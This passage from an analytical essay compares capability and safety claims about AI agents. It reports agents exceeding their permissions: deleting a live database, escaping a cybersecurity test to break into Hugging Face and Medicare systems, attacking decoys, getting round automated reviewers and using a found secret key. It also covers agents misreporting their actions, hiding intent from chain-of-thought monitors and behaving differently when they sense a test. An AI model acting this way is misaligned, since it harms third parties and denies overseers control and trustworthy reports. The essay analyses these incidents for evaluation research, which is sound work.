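People can also be wrong about a capability they use every day. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small, it covered code the programmers already knew well, and the tools have improved since. METR couldn't reliably establish from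 its later estimates whether AI now made programmers faster. Still, without the timed comparison, the programmers in the trial would have gone on recommending tools that slowed them down.

The gap between coding activity and finished software is harder to see, because each measurement can be correct. According to MIT Sloan, researchers hear that developers can now do in minutes what used to take a day. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows each activity after developers had adopted three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

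| Activity | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues didn't assign the AI coding tools at random, so the developers who adopted them may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. Among other checks for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

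They attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For example, in a single stage of production that gives the two equal weight, doubling AI output alone raises final output by 21%, and even unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%.

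On this account, the tools do what their sellers say, and the mistake is to assume that more code means proportionately more software. A manager who counted commits would not notice the mistake. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and we can't yet tell which from the data. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use.

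These errors are expensive but rarely permanent. A firm that pays for too many AI tools can cancel its subscriptions. Developers who followed the mistaken 2020 scaling rule could train their next model differently.

### Four kinds of failure

The table below gives examples of failures, sorted by how visible they are and whether people can recover from them. Most come from cases already described, but nobody has observed the safety failure in the last cell.

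| | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Capability: a change to a model's design makes a training run break down. Safety: Waymo's cars enter closed freeway lanes without hurting anyone, and the company stops driving on freeways. | Capability: an airliner's systems fail and it crashes. Safety: one of Uber's self-driving test cars kills a pedestrian. |
| Hidden | Capability: programmers think AI tools have made them faster when they are slower. Safety: a model stops writing down its intention to cheat and goes on cheating. | Capability: an insurer's agent makes mistakes that delay patients' treatment before the firm notices. Safety: researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, and after its release nobody can correct or stop it. |

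Capability and safety failures look much alike in three of the four cells. When a failure is visible and recoverable, both kinds of developer fix it, and much of the everyday work in both fields consists of such fixes. When a failure is visible and deadly, customers and regulators demand a very low failure rate, whether the claim was about capability or safety. The airliner and the Uber car could each be an example of either kind, since a fatal crash refutes both the claim that a vehicle can make the journey and the claim that it is safe. The best-measured examples of hidden but recoverable failures are about capabilities.

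Capability claims also have an example of a failure that is hidden and not recoverable. Late treatment can do a patient lasting harm, but the insurer still learns of the mistake and can correct the agent or go back to using staff. An air crash also does irreversible harm to the passengers, but it makes later flights safer. The safety failure in the last cell would leave people unable to correct anything, so nobody could learn from it. It is the only such example in the table, and the asymmetry between the fields depends on that example.

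A mistake about capabilities could help cause such a failure. Developers often argue that a system is safe because it can't do serious damage, and METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research is a claim of this sort. If a time horizon estimate were too low by a factor of 24 and nobody had other evidence, a developer might release a system with safeguards meant for a much weaker one. Claims that a system can't do something should therefore require as much evidence as safety claims.

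### How likely is the worst case?

Nobody has observed a failure of that kind with AI, so people disagree about how much weight to give the possibility. One reader of Griffin's note objected that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with new models arriving more often and in smaller steps. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a mistaken safety assessment might first cause a small, visible accident, and developers could correct the mistake before it became dangerous. Griffin agrees that much depends on the size of these steps. Bowkis and colleagues agree too, and their plan for having each generation of agents help align the next relies on the gap between generations staying small.

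But small steps help only if the faults stay visible. METR raised the possibility that models may get better at hiding misbehaviour about as fast as they become more capable, in which case there may be no small accident to learn from. Griffin also has a worry about timing that applies even if faults are visible. Solving alignment eventually would do little good unless researchers solved it for each level of capability before systems reached that level.

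Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that people generally find it easier to evaluate work than to produce it, and that alignment researchers can make measurable improvements step by step, the method that works for capabilities. Even so, he thought the burden of proof should always be on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

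Researchers could measure how often reviewers miss errors before relying on their reviews. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle flaws into philosophical arguments and testing whether people who can't spot them unaided can do so with AI help. A team that found 95 of 100 planted errors would have a fair idea of how well it catches the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, but it would know much less about how well it catches mistakes like the file called "scheming_test.py", which no human researcher would be likely to make.

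## Is staying within its permissions a matter of reliability or of safety?

Some claims belong to both reliability and safety. A firm giving an agent access to its accounts wants to know that the agent will do only what the firm has authorised. Safety researchers want to know the same thing, since people can hardly control an agent that ignores the limits they set. If sellers have to show that an agent never exceeds its permissions, they have to support a universal safety claim to sell their product, much as the parity reply would lead us to expect.

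Let P(x) be the set of actions that an agent may take in case x, and A(x) the set that it does take. The claim is then:

∀x ∈ X: A(x) ⊆ P(x)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The formula doesn't include the task, and an agent can finish a task by exceeding its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes a simulated job in which a user wanted fake accounts added to a test workspace. The model was denied access through the ordinary route, so it went to the underlying database with administrator rights, without asking. An evaluator who checked only whether the accounts appeared could have scored that run as a success.

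Reliability engineers would count it as a failure when an agent exceeds its permissions. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures alongside wrong answers, and Rabanser and colleagues also recorded broken rules on τ-bench. Both fields use the same formula, but safety researchers apply it to a buyer's routine cases and also to cases where the agent has a strong reason to break the rules or a good chance of getting away with it.

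### Agents that exceeded their permissions

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this and an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent as reliability failures. Both agents were technically able to take these actions but lacked permission.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to have neither the permission nor the means to do this. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, told his staff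 to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". So people describe a small case as unreliability and a large one as a safety incident, though either would refute the claim that an agent stays within its permissions.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic has since counted four incidents. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 23 October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

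In late September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security gives no date for the break-in, so it is unclear from its report how long the access went unnoticed.

Developers can quickly detect when a model they are monitoring exceeds its permissions. On 20 September a model OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although the company meant it to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. The owner of a government website cannot monitor someone else's agent in this way.

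Developers can also search their records afterwards. Anthropic scanned test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This gives some reassurance about past tests, though Claude may share the blind spots of the models it reviewed, since they belong to the same family.

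Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts isn't a failure rate either. To calculate one, Anthropic would need to know how many of those runs gave Claude a way to reach a real system and some reason to do so. Pan and colleagues advise against calculating rates from incident reports unless someone has recorded the exposure, such as hours of work or the number of times agents used their tools.

### Two tests that rank the same models differently

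Testers can measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions by building situations in which it might do so. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted decoys outside the assigned target that a model could attack to get the answer more easily. OpenAI had not trained Astra on such decoys, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

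AISI used simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left an internet connection open by accident. It checked for supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the outside world, so the attacks reached no real target. The table compares the results with three of OpenAI's own tests. All four tests ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

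| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a decoy outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get round a warning or block at work | 64% | 19% |
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but much more dangerous in AISI's. This may be partly because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model can look safer because its attacks fail. But AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), reports that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions more often than Sol, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Some runs also ended because they ran out of budget, and the rates of completed attacks might have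 been higher with longer runs.

The rate at which a model stays within its permissions depends heavily on D, the population of cases. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks to the model with more confidence, and cited a decoy result of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the warnings in the system card, which now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

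### How much depends on the instructions

In AISI's test, Astra attacked outside targets much less often when the instructions explicitly put the internet out of bounds. It did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) with that instruction. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) according to the system card, lower than the 29.2% that AISI published later.

This supports the reliability reading, because it suggests that unclear permissions caused much of the misbehaviour, and a careful customer can write clearer ones. But a firm can't list every action it wouldn't want, and two violations are enough to refute the universal claim. Even for these scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate with clear instructions is about 1.3%.

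Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A junior employee who did this would be in trouble, but his manager would also have to explain why nobody had answered the question, and firms that leave agents unattended will often be in the manager's position.

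### What a simulated rate can show

AISI mainly cautions that models may act differently when they spot signs of a simulation. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulated world. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real systems. However, in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted out of bounds.

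The doubt applies to good results too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

AISI's result does establish the existential claim that, in some simulated conditions, Astra attacks outsiders whom nobody asked it to attack. It also gives a rate for those conditions, but customers don't usually give an agent a nearly impossible hacking exercise with its safeguards off. OpenAI similarly said that the summer's outside tests did not reflect ordinary deployment.

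Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary task in 10,000 puts Astra in a comparable position and that it then misbehaves 29.2% of the time. The overall rate would be about one in 34,000. A buyer would need roughly 100,000 tasks without a violation to rule out a rate that high, and few buyers would run so many before deciding. Tasks that put the agent in that position might also become more common as people give it harder work. If the agent misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was watching, even 100,000 clean tasks done under supervision would be very little evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

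AISI built its test around a failure that models had already shown. It regards predicting new kinds of failure as an urgent, unsolved technical problem.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar for safety and alignment. The model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also described what it had done less accurately than the earlier model did.

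This is strong evidence that reliability claims are universal, as safety claims are. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing hard tasks, so a developer that needed only a few impressive successes could have sold it. OpenAI held it back because it did not reliably stay within limits and report its actions honestly, which customers also need from an agent that works alone. A seller who calls an agent dependable is claiming that it won't do certain things, as well as that it will do others.

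The case also shows how completing tasks can conflict with staying within permissions. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping short when a task gets hard. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. Pan and colleagues cite a similar pattern in experiments where agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some arrangements, longer chains broke authorisation rules more often even when they completed more tasks, and a firm that measured only completion would then choose the longer chain.

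But OpenAI held the model back because of its own tests, before any customer had used it. The company may have been anticipating what customers would accept. Jain referred to users when she explained the decision, saying that OpenAI sets an extremely high standard for models it ships to them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Still, the decision came within days of OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models and during public alarm over its agents, so commercial caution, fear of regulators and concern about safety could all have led to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists unauthorised action by the model itself as a route to severe cyber harm, separate from misuse by criminals. Most of that harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

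### Known lapses in models on sale

Customers buy agents with published violation rates, so they do not insist on a universal claim. OpenAI reports such rates for models it sells. It tested them in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of tests, and in 8.0% when OpenAI gave it the standard instructions on when to ask for approval. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower.

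OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff is a better guide to normal use. Astra received 34 flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks, for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73. If a violation cost a firm $10,000 on average, Astra's rate would add about $6 to the expected cost of each task. Many firms would pay that for work that costs $20 when an employee does it. The tolerance answer therefore seems to describe how buyers behave, even for a property that safety researchers would like to be absolute.

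Many buyers wouldn't see the problem. A firm that tried Astra on 300 such tasks would have about an 83% chance of no serious violation. Even if one happened, the firm might miss it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model used a secret key it had found to read workplace messages. The user would probably have been pleased to learn the cause of the duplicates.

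OpenAI's count may also be too low. Its monitor relied partly on the model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and the company reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating text there. Highly destructive actions would usually be visible without the chain of thought, but subtler ones might not be. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

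OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra after AISI's finding of unsanctioned attacks. The day after AISI published the finding, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. AISI had switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks, and OpenAI had extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra. These facts are reasonable grounds for a claim about how often the whole product exceeds its permissions, but not for the claim that the agent never does.

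### Limits the agent cannot override

A firm can avoid relying on the agent's restraint by making forbidden actions impossible. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. Any consequential action would have to pass separate checks that the agent can't waive. If an agent has no means of making a payment, the firm knows without running thousands of trials that it won't make an unauthorised one. This kind of reasoning from structure, which Dijkstra recommended, can support a universal claim about narrow agents.

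The proof then depends on a barrier that the agent cannot get past. At Replit, instructions were not enough. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got past the limits meant to contain them. AISI warns that monitoring and sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents, may become less dependable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Late in 2026, AISI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated company network, a task it had expected no model released that year to manage. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had already put the model on general sale, and said the public version had stricter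 safeguards than the one AISI tested. Because AISI had asked the model to break in, the result doesn't show that it exceeds its permissions. But it does make a sandbox weaker evidence that the model can't exceed them. If an agent could get through the barrier, its buyer needs evidence that it won't try, and a few hundred tasks without a violation can't provide that.
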